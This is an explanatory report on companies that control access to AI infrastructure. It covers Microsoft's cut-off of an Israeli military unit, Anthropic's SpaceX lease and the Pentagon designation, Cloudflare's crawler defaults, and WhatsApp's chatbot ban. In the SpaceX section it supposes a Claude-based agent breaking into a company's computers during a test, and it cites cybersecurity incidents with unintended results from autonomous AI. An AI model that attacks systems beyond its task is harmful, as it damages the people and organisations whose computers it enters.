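Employees had been protesting for more than a year before the cut-off. The group No Azure for Apartheid demanded that Microsoft end all ties with the Israeli military. It organised sit-ins and encampments and interrupted executives' speeches, including one by Nadella in May 2025. In late August protesters occupied Smith's office. More than a dozen employees were fired or arrested over the protests.

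This pressure helped prompt the first review, which Microsoft said it had begun in response to concerns from employees and the public. But that review found nothing wrong, and Microsoft disabled no services until the Guardian published specific allegations based on internal documents. The timing suggests that the Guardian's report was decisive. Employees could embarrass the company, but most knew no more than the public about what Unit 8200 was storing.

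But the two kinds of pressure are hard to separate, because some of the Guardian's sources worked for Microsoft. The protests may have encouraged them to talk, and probably made it harder for the company to let a second review drag on. Smith announced the decision in a message to staff that opened by acknowledging how many of them cared about the subject. Hossam Nasr, an organiser Microsoft had fired, called the cut-off a "significant and unprecedented win", but objected that it covered only a small subset of services for one unit.

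Shareholders had less influence. In July 2025, 60 investors asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misused its AI tools. They held $80 million in shares, less than 0.003% of the company. In December, shareholders rejected a proposal to assess the company's human rights checks.

European law may have mattered more than Microsoft's public statements suggest. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. It also noted that the Netherlands was working on similar legislation. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft was believed to be worried about legal and regulatory risks in Europe. Because the calls were stored there, critics could turn to European regulators and courts,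 which they could not have done if the archive had stayed in Israel.

### What Microsoft changed in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Microsoft sent a team to Israel to examine how its local office dealt with the defence ministry. The head of that office, Alon Haimovich, announced his departure in May, and several other managers also left. Globes links this to suspicions that the office had not been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Azure. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* adds that headquarters apparently feared that other organisations were also breaking the terms and that the local office knew. Microsoft declined to comment on either report.

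Covington completed its work without changing its factual findings, and Microsoft published its summary on 4 June. It announced five areas of change:

- a stronger review before signing contracts related to national security;
- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its acceptable use and national security policies, and of how they apply when a project or political situation changes;
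- more guidance for employees on what the policies forbid and when to report a concern;
- more ways to report one, including a channel that accepts anonymous reports, which Microsoft had introduced the previous autumn.

The second change concerns employees who hold a foreign government's security clearance. They may know what a customer is doing but be legally unable to tell headquarters. Microsoft says it will continue to obey clearance laws, so it can clarify what these employees may report but cannot remove the restriction.

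All five changes depend on asking better questions before a sale and on employees speaking up. Microsoft announced no new technical monitoring of customers or contract prohibitions. That is consistent with its promise of privacy, and it fits a case in which people knew most of the warning signs. But customers can give false answers, and employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over protests may doubt that reporting a concern is safe, even though Microsoft's policy forbids retaliation.

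The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the summary for leaving out the departures in Israel and points out that nobody examined the data itself. Shortly before Haimovich's departure, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Amnesty International and three other groups had asked Microsoft to release the investigation's findings, which the summary covers in only a few paragraphs. Outsiders can't tell from the summary which subscriptions Microsoft disabled, how many, or whether it found breaches by other units.

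Microsoft has probably lost business because of the dispute, though it is hard to say how much, since Israeli ministries were already moving to Amazon and Google under Nimbus. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to those two companies in recent months, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The defence ministry was due to renew a contract with Microsoft at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

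## Anthropic's rented computing power: the SpaceX lease and the Pentagon designation

Unit 8200 apparently moved its recordings off Microsoft's servers within days, but an AI developer that rents hundreds of thousands of chips can't leave a supplier so easily. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced two threats to its supply of computing power. It rented a data centre from a competitor whose chief executive claimed a right to take it back, and the US defence secretary told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

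### A data centre leased from a rival

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing power at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) gives the data centre's size as more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts. SpaceX had taken over xAI, Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude.

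Anthropic needed chips quickly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, while the company had planned for tenfold growth. Anthropic had been limiting how much customers could use Claude. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that the company used the new capacity to raise those limits, including for its programming tool, Claude Code.

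SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it had moved its own training to a newer data centre, Colossus 2. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Colossus 1 contains several types of chip, and Anthropic uses it for inference. Mixing chips slows training, because the faster ones must wait for the slower ones, but it matters less in inference, where different groups of chips can process different users' requests. If SpaceX took Colossus 1 back, the loss would probably affect Anthropic's customers before its researchers.

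### Musk's claim to "reclaim the compute"

Three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). He now wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. He compared the lease to SpaceX's practice of launching competitors' satellites on fair terms.

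In the same series of posts, Musk said SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Claude did things that "harm humanity". The press release did not mention this condition. Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract contained it, and Euronews (2026) also reported no confirmation. Musk may have been describing an actual clause or justifying the deal to followers who remembered his insults.

SpaceX had to disclose some of the lease's terms because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it did not publish the agreements themselves. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, asked SpaceX in May whether it had considered filing them. SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts on which it did not substantially depend, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The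 termination terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two companies' filings concern notice periods and do not mention harm to humanity. But these terms are summaries, and the full contracts could include other grounds for ending the lease.

### How long the lease lasts

SpaceX first disclosed the terms on 20 May. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity was still being added. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion, but either party could end the agreement early with 90 days' notice.

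Musk gave a different account eight days later. He wrote that SpaceX had committed to lease out Colossus for 180 days, not for years, after which either side could end the lease with 90 days' notice. Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* notes that SpaceX's filing had not mentioned a six-month lease. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term and would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". He had also told Anthropic that SpaceX might need the chips back if computing power became very scarce.

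Later filings by the two companies changed the picture again:

| Account | Monthly price | When either side can first give notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first public filing, 20 May | $1.25 billion | No waiting period mentioned | Not stated |
| Musk on X, 28 May | Not stated | After 180 days | About the end of January 2027 |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | $1.25 billion | After three months | Early November 2026 |
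| Anthropic's filing, 26 October | About $3.1 billion at full capacity | January and March 2027, under separate agreements | Early April and the end of May 2027 |

The date for Musk's version assumes that the lease began on 6 May and that the notice period follows the 180 days. He may instead have added the prospectus's three-month initial period to its 90 days' notice, which makes about 180 days. In that case the two accounts agree, and Musk merely described the terms confusingly.

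By June the deal also included part of Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000 GPUs. An average month has 730 hours, so the price per chip-hour was:

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.27

That is more than two and a half times the $2 in the earlier example of renting 10,000 chips. Part of the difference is that newer chips cost more to rent, but Anthropic was also renting in a hurry during a shortage.

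Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its own share sale, describes a much larger arrangement. The two companies had signed and amended several agreements since May. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes a total of up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, with the full monthly rate expected from December. The companies can reduce or cancel that amount under certain conditions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

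The new terms protect Anthropic better than those of June, since SpaceX can't give notice until 2027. If it gave notice then, Anthropic would have three months to replace the chips, compared with 30 days under AWS's standard agreement. SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity because advanced chips were so scarce. That scarcity would also make it hard for Anthropic to find replacements. Anthropic does have other suppliers, and Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that it would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

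### What a harm condition would add

Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can take back its chips with 90 days' notice, without relying on a harm clause. It might do so because Grok needs them, another tenant offers more, or Musk has changed his mind about Anthropic. A harm clause would matter mainly before the initial periods end, or if SpaceX wanted to act immediately. Skipping the notice period would cost SpaceX up to three months' fees, about $9.3 billion at the full rate, minus whatever it earned from other uses of the chips.

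That cost gives SpaceX a strong reason not to invoke the condition. A customer that SpaceX called "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg later reported that this was Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. An analyst quoted by Roytburg estimated in May that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year. At those figures, weakening Claude to help Grok would make little financial sense, though it could become more attractive if Grok grew or other tenants were waiting. Another investor, Gene Munster, estimated an 80% chance that the deal would still exist in two years and attributed the remaining risk to Musk's history of changing his mind.

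### Why a published safety rule is different

Musk's condition is harder for Anthropic to plan around than a published safety rule. Suppose an AI agent built on Claude broke into a company's computers during a badly designed test. AWS's acceptable use policy specifically covers attacks on computer systems, so AWS and Anthropic would know which rule applied, even if they disagreed about who was at fault. Under Musk's condition, SpaceX and Anthropic would have to decide whether one break-in harms "humanity". That phrase could also cover job losses, a chatbot's medical advice or political answers that Musk dislikes.

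Broad wording can be useful, because nobody can list every dangerous thing a future model might do. AWS's policy also includes a vague category, "serious harm". Who decides what counts as harm therefore matters more than how vague the wording is. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumes that Musk himself would decide and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Musk would have a financial interest in the decision, because his company sells a rival model and has other uses for the chips. If SpaceX ended the lease, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was safety or business, especially since Musk has already said that he might need the chips back for his own business.

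SpaceX would also have difficulty finding out what Claude was doing, since it couldn't tell from power use and network traffic whether a model was giving good advice. Unless Anthropic let it read customers' conversations, SpaceX would have to rely on news reports or Anthropic's own disclosures. Anthropic's S-1 cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of how autonomous AI can produce unintended results, according to Hindustan Times. If a company could lose its data centre over such an admission, it would have a reason to disclose less about its models' failures.

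Taking the chips back would also not remove a harmful model from use, because Anthropic could keep running it on machines rented elsewhere, with less capacity for everyone. Microsoft disabled only the services it suspected an Israeli military unit of misusing and let the ministry explain itself. SpaceX could adopt a similar procedure by defining serious harm, naming an independent assessor and letting a customer fix the problem before losing its chips. It could apply the rule to every tenant, including Google, which Willison reports has also bought capacity from xAI. Such a rule would be a default limit, whereas Musk's statement is more like advance notice of a possible cut-off.

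Anthropic would have some legal protection if the clause exists. American courts generally expect a company with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith, so Anthropic could argue that SpaceX had invented a safety concern to help Grok. But a lawsuit takes months or years, and damages paid later would not help Anthropic serve customers in the meantime. For that, it would need a judge to order SpaceX to keep the machines running during the case.

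### Anthropic's refusal of "all lawful use"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over limits that Anthropic had set as a supplier. It had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI developer to install models on the government's classified networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that it accept "all lawful use", and Anthropic declined.

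Both sides had reasonable concerns. A military that relies on a model doesn't want a private company to decide, during an operation, which lawful tasks the model may perform. Anthropic worried that the law permitted uses the company considered dangerous, and that current models were too unreliable to choose targets without human supervision. Its two restrictions were much narrower than Musk's harm condition, and the Pentagon knew about them in advance.

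Before the talks collapsed, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders. They also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would allow the Pentagon to keep the company's products out of its systems. The threats were hard to reconcile, because together they treated Claude as both something the military needed and something it had to remove.

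### What officials demanded and what the clouds did

On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with the company.

Taken literally, this would have cut off much of Anthropic's computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic and sell to the military, so they would have had to choose between their Pentagon contracts and renting machines to Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. Losing the $200 million contract was a minor threat by comparison, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

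Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March was much narrower. National Law Review reports he found that Claude's presence in Pentagon systems was a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The order did not prohibit contractors from using Claude for other customers or selling computing power to Anthropic.

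The cloud companies followed the formal order rather than the post. Within days, Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to all its customers except the Pentagon and keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Google and Amazon took the same position. Later in March, a government lawyer acknowledged at a court hearing that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in work unrelated to the department.

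The narrow reading was legally sound, but it also let the three companies keep earning money from selling Claude and renting computers to Anthropic without defying an order. It's hard to know what they would have done if the formal order had matched Hegseth's post. Microsoft went somewhat further than it had to by filing a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit.

Anthropic's later deals suggest that the broad demand had little effect on its supply of chips. In April, Hindustan Times reports, Anthropic finalised an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. In May it leased Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which launches satellites for the US military and so is one of the contractors Hegseth's post addressed.

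Smaller contractors had a harder time. Federal contracts prohibit the use of excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract", and National Law Review notes that the boundary is unclear. A contractor may use accounting software built on Claude, or an office program with Claude embedded in it, for both military and civilian work. Contractors have also received requests, in varying forms, to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. Some may remove Claude completely, just as some sellers of Nvidia chips refused every neocloud with Chinese tenants. Amazon can afford lawyers and separate systems for its Pentagon work, but a small engineering firm may find it cheaper to switch to another model.

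### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. One of them, Section 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that this definition did not fit a company openly enforcing its contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found the designation unconstitutional, because the government had used it to retaliate against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

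The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. It accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

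This stretches the ordinary idea of a supply chain attack, in which someone secretly tampers with a product. Anthropic had told its customer about the restrictions. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

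Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could have ended the contract without labeling the company a security threat. The court was unconvinced, noting that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen to more than $900 billion since the exclusion and accepting that the department could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each use of Claude. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. The California court had reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation.

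The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the other words in the definition do. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked, even if the restrictions were lawful and the contractor acted in good faith. National Law Review gives the example of a software provider that can cut off customers for not paying. On the majority's reasoning, the provider might qualify as a risk because it could deny the government access. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade group CCIA, calls the ruling troubling because it creates uncertainty for contractors.

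The ruling affects any gatekeeper that sells to the Pentagon. A cloud company that disabled a US military unit's services over suspected surveillance, as Microsoft did to an Israeli unit, might risk the same designation. It could still set a rule against such surveillance, but before enforcing the rule it would have to consider the risk of losing its other defence business. Companies that don't sell to the Pentagon have less to lose.

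On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the decision, arguing that it gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

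Anthropic's victory in California does not lift the ban in the meantime. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the ban as an active requirement because the two designations rest on separate laws. The ban applies to Pentagon work, and the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### Government pressure through a supplier

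SpaceX controls the machines in Colossus 1 and could switch them off, while Hegseth depended on suppliers to switch off Anthropic's rented chips. His demand was aimed at every military contractor, so it could have done far more damage than the loss of one data centre. But the contractors' lawyers found that the law required much less than he had demanded.

The government also had to explain its decision in written findings under named laws, and two courts examined those findings and reached different results. If SpaceX gave notice in 2027, it would not have to tell Anthropic why. Musk would not have to show that Claude had harmed anyone, and a court would probably consider only whether SpaceX had followed the contract.

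Officials could exploit this difference by privately suggesting that a supplier with large government contracts stop serving Anthropic, instead of issuing another order. The supplier could then use its ordinary right to end the contract on 90 days' notice and give a commercial reason or none. There is no public evidence that officials have pressured SpaceX in this way, and its business with Anthropic grew after the designation.

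American law offers some protection against this. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. Anthropic could rely on that ruling if officials pressed a supplier to drop the company over its public statements. However, it would need evidence of the pressure, and a supplier hoping for government contracts might be reluctant to provide any.

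## Cloudflare's default block on AI crawlers

Even with enough chips, an AI developer has to collect text to train on, and about a fifth of the world's websites reach their visitors through Cloudflare, an American company. In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default on newly added sites. By late 2026 it had revised the default to restrict fewer sites and rely more on AI companies' cooperation.

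### How Cloudflare recognises a crawler

A crawler downloads a web page, then follows its links to download more pages. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI developers use them to gather training text. Chatbots also use programs, which Cloudflare calls agents, to fetch pages while a user waits for an answer.

Website owners have long used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which parts of a site they may visit, but a crawler can ignore it. The file also doesn't control what a company does with a page after copying it, as Gary Illyes of Google explained in a video described in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Illyes*.

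Cloudflare can enforce a website owner's wishes because every request for a page on the site goes to Cloudflare's computers first. They normally send back a stored copy or forward the request to the owner's server. To block a crawler, they return an error message instead.

Most crawlers send a name with each request, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler. Anyone can copy a name, so Cloudflare can compare the request's internet address with those the operator has published, or check a cryptographic signature. To catch crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers, Cloudflare looks for traffic patterns that no human reader would produce, such as thousands of requests in a few minutes.

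These checks can show who is copying a page but not why, because a request looks the same whether the text will go into a search index or a training set. Cloudflare therefore depends largely on crawler operators to declare their purpose, just as a cloud company depends on its customers to say what they are training.

### What changed in July 2025

Cloudflare introduced an optional block in 2024, which Fortune (2024) described as a free "easy button" for shutting out all crawlers with one click. From July 2025, Cloudflare asked the owner of every new domain at sign-up whether to allow AI crawlers. Owners could change their answer at any time in their Cloudflare account dashboard. Existing sites kept their settings.

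Cloudflare (2025) said it blocks AI crawlers "by default", but it asks customers about this at sign-up, so the block is partly a default and partly a compulsory choice. Unlike Nvidia's opt-in location software, the block does not need the consent of the company it affects.

Cloudflare says it manages and protects traffic for 20% of the web. W3Techs, which surveys the technology behind websites, has published a similar figure. Cloudflare is the only source for the number of requests blocked. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told Wired in December 2025 that the company had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots since 1 July, or roughly 2.7 billion a day. That total includes requests to sites that had chosen the optional block, and it counts a crawler's repeated attempts to load the same page separately.

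Nobody appears to have independently measured how much training data AI companies have lost because of Cloudflare. The best outside evidence concerns robots.txt and predates the default. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. It found that within a year, restrictions came to cover about 5% of all the text in C4, but at least 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. The sites that object to AI training are therefore often the ones developers most want.

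### Why a default reaches more sites

Few owners used the optional tools. In July 2025 Cloudflare reported that only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains on its network had a robots.txt file, and that 7.8% of those files barred GPTBot:

0.37 × 0.078 ≈ 2.9% of the domains

Fewer than 5% of the robots.txt files barred Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Many owners who objected to AI training had probably blocked only the crawler they had heard of. An owner who relies on robots.txt has to learn the name of each new crawler and add it to the file, whereas Cloudflare can update its own list for every site that uses its block.

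Defaults also work because people leave settings alone. Suppose a million new sites join Cloudflare and one owner in ten changes the setting. An optional block would cover at most 100,000 sites, while a default block would cover at least 900,000. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found a similar effect in an American company's pension plan. About half of employees took part when they had to sign up, compared with 86% when the company enrolled them automatically.

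Cloudflare's later figures are higher, but they do not isolate the effect of its default:

| Date | Company figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | More than 1 million | Customers that had chosen the one-click block |
| September 2025 | 3.8 million | Domains that use a robots.txt file managed by Cloudflare to refuse training |
| September 2026 | 17% | Sites on its network that restrict AI training by any method |

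The September 2025 figure comes from Cloudflare's announcement of a new way to state preferences in robots.txt (Cloudflare, 2025). A customer can own many domains, so the first two figures are not directly comparable. Publishers also became more hostile to AI companies over this period, and some would have refused to allow AI training without being asked. The default probably increased the number of restricted sites, but the published figures are not enough to measure the increase.

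### Charging for each crawl

Cloudflare announced "pay per crawl" on the same day as the default block. ITPro reported that the feature was in private preview for selected customers and that publishers would set the price. When a crawler requests a page that costs money, Cloudflare returns the price with error code 402, "Payment Required". The crawler can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay. Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site owner.

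At a tenth of a cent per page, copying three billion pages would cost $3 million. That is modest compared with the estimated $50 million it cost to train GPT-4, but more than most university groups can afford. Pricing therefore favours the developers that already have the most computing power.

In July 2026 Cloudflare introduced a new version of its charging scheme, Pay Per Use, which pays site owners when their content appears in a chatbot's answers, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. Cloudflare named two partners in the announcement, Ceramic.AI and You.com, both far smaller than OpenAI or Google.

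The change reflects how publishers lose money. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary, about half as often as without one. Paying publishers when their pages are used addresses that loss better than paying them when pages are copied, but use is harder to check. Cloudflare can count how often a crawler copies a page, but it needs the AI company's help to find out which pages contributed to an answer.

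### The dispute over Google's crawler

Site owners can block GPTBot without disappearing from ChatGPT's search results, because OpenAI uses a separate crawler for search. Googlebot, however, collects pages for both Google's search engine and its AI products. Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot also have more than one purpose. Cloudflare argued that publishers "cannot afford" to block Googlebot, so they have to accept that Google will use their work in its AI summaries. According to Engadget, Cloudflare claims that this gives Google access to about twice as much information as the leading AI companies.

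Site owners can refuse some of Google's AI uses by naming "Google-Extended" in robots.txt. This stops Google from training future Gemini models on the site or using it to inform answers in the Gemini app. Google says this does not affect a site's place in search, but Digiday points out that the site's content can still appear in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. In May 2025, a Google DeepMind executive testified in a US antitrust case that the search division could train its AI features on pages whose owners had opted out.

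On 1 July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced separate Cloudflare controls for search, training and agents. From 15 September, Cloudflare would apply the strictest relevant rule to any crawler with several purposes, so an owner who blocked training would also block Googlebot. The rule would also cover owners who had used the old one-click block, unless they opted out in time. Engadget reported that free accounts would move to the new defaults too.

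The plan put pressure on Google, but Cloudflare's customers would have suffered first, by dropping out of search results. In August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) described one user's unverified complaint that this was already happening.

Cloudflare softened the plan before the deadline. According to PPC Land, it introduced an option on 21 August to "disallow" training. This option writes a refusal into robots.txt but still admits cooperating crawlers for search. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presented the result on 15 September as a model it shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

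#### The defaults since September 2026

For new sites that carry advertising, Cloudflare's recommended settings now allow search, disallow training, and block agents on pages with ads. For new sites without advertising, the settings allow all three. Cloudflare treats an advertisement as a sign that the owner wants human visitors.

Owners can choose among four settings for training: allow it, disallow it, block it on pages with ads, or block it everywhere. IT-Administrator's *Sichtbar bleiben, KI-Training verweigern* reports that Cloudflare converted existing customers' choices to the new system automatically, and that most did not need to do anything.

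Cloudflare admits Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot to sites that disallow training because it has labelled their operators "Accountable". To earn the label, an operator must let site owners refuse training and AI summaries, show them how it uses individual pages, and confirm publicly that refusing training won't lower a site's search ranking. An operator can also qualify by promising to meet these conditions by a certain date, as Microsoft did. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) notes that Bing's support for the robots.txt refusal was still pending.

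Cloudflare has replaced its technical block on these crawlers with a request. Cloudflare can detect whether Googlebot visited a page but not whether Google trained on it. Google-Extended existed long before the dispute, so Cloudflare gained little from Google on training. The commitments on AI summaries and page-level information are more useful, if the companies keep them.

#### Regulators and a shared opt-out

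Competition regulators were already examining Google's position. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority set rules for Google's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google was using publishers' content for AI without fair payment or a real chance to refuse.

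Google has since introduced a control that lets website owners keep their content out of AI Overviews, and made it available worldwide in August 2026. Regulatory pressure probably helped, since regulators, unlike Cloudflare, can impose penalties.

Around the end of October, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single robots.txt entry refusing AI training, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. With the entry, drafted by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, website owners would no longer have to name each company's crawler. Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* reports that Anthropic already supports the entry, that Microsoft will from 1 February 2027, and that Google plans to in early 2027. OpenAI promised support in the coming months.

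The proposal isn't an official internet standard, and a site owner who leaves out the entry expresses no preference. Using it will therefore be optional unless Cloudflare or another intermediary adds the entry to sites automatically.

### Objections and Cloudflare's replies

Critics object that one company should not have so much influence over who can read the web. Cloudflare replies that site owners make the decision and can change any setting. This answer works well for large publishers with technical staff but is less convincing for the many small sites that never change the default. Cloudflare also decides which crawlers count as training crawlers and which operators are Accountable. Lee and Becker themselves call the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth".

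Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in these decisions. It sells tools for managing bots and wants to run the market in which AI companies pay for content. A strict default makes both more valuable. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls Cloudflare a "toll keeper" and questions whether it has enough leverage to make AI companies pay.

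The same article argues that the restrictions will most hurt smaller and newer developers, which cannot afford deals with publishers and did not copy the web before the restrictions began. Researchers and archives may face similar difficulties, because Cloudflare blocks bots by default until it has verified them. Cloudflare says it is making verification more open, and that an operator has to show only that it identifies itself honestly and does not abuse its access. That would help an established archive more than a student with a home-made crawler. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their system may not suit people who cannot risk being identified.

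A block that relies on crawlers' declared names gives dishonest crawlers an advantage, because it restricts only those that identify themselves truthfully. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all crawlers, then asked Perplexity's service about them and received detailed answers. Perplexity denied the accusation and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic. It can block only the disguised crawlers it detects, and its figures omit those it misses.

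### Restricting data instead of chips

Cloudflare's figures suggest that its customers' restrictions cover a small part of the web. If it serves 20% of websites and 17% of those restrict training:

0.20 × 0.17 ≈ 3.4% of all websites

The blocked share of valuable text is probably larger, since news publishers are among the most eager to refuse AI crawlers. But developers can often get the same text from an older copy, a licensed collection or a site that has republished it.

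Cloudflare's 2025 crawler block mainly restricts newcomers and access to recent material. It does not remove text that established companies had already collected, which they can reuse for every later model. A cloud company, by contrast, can interrupt a developer's work at any time.

Restricting data also does not cap the size of a training run. A developer can train a larger model on the text it already has, train on that text several times, or use another model to generate more. Losing access to news sites might make a model less accurate about recent events without making it worse at writing software.

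Withholding data could matter more where a dangerous skill depends on specialised material that few sites hold, such as detailed laboratory data on viruses. The owner of such a site could use Cloudflare to keep crawlers out. But the default depends on whether a page carries ads, not on what it contains, so a scientific database without ads would be open to training unless its owner changed the setting.

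## WhatsApp's ban on general chatbots and Apple's review of AI apps

Many people use AI models on their phones. Meta decides which businesses may send messages on WhatsApp, and Apple decides which apps most iPhone owners can install. In January 2026, Meta banned rival chatbots from WhatsApp, but competition authorities have since made it readmit them for users in 32 countries. Also in January, Apple privately threatened to remove xAI's chatbot Grok from the App Store but kept it there.

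### A contract clause against chatbots

Companies use the WhatsApp Business API, a connection between their computers and WhatsApp, to send order updates and answer customers' questions. AI companies also used it to offer chatbots. OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and smaller firms such as Luzia and Poke gave their assistants phone numbers that people could add as contacts. According to 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp bans AI chatbots from using its business API* (2025), this suited people whose mobile plans exempt WhatsApp from data charges. Kirkwood (2026) notes in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* that OpenAI reported 50 million people were using ChatGPT this way.

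On 15 October 2025 Meta added a section on "AI Providers" to WhatsApp's business terms. It covers developers of large language models, general-purpose assistants "or similar technologies as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". These developers may not use their connection to WhatsApp, directly or indirectly, to offer AI when it is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". Meta also decides, at its sole discretion, what counts as primary.

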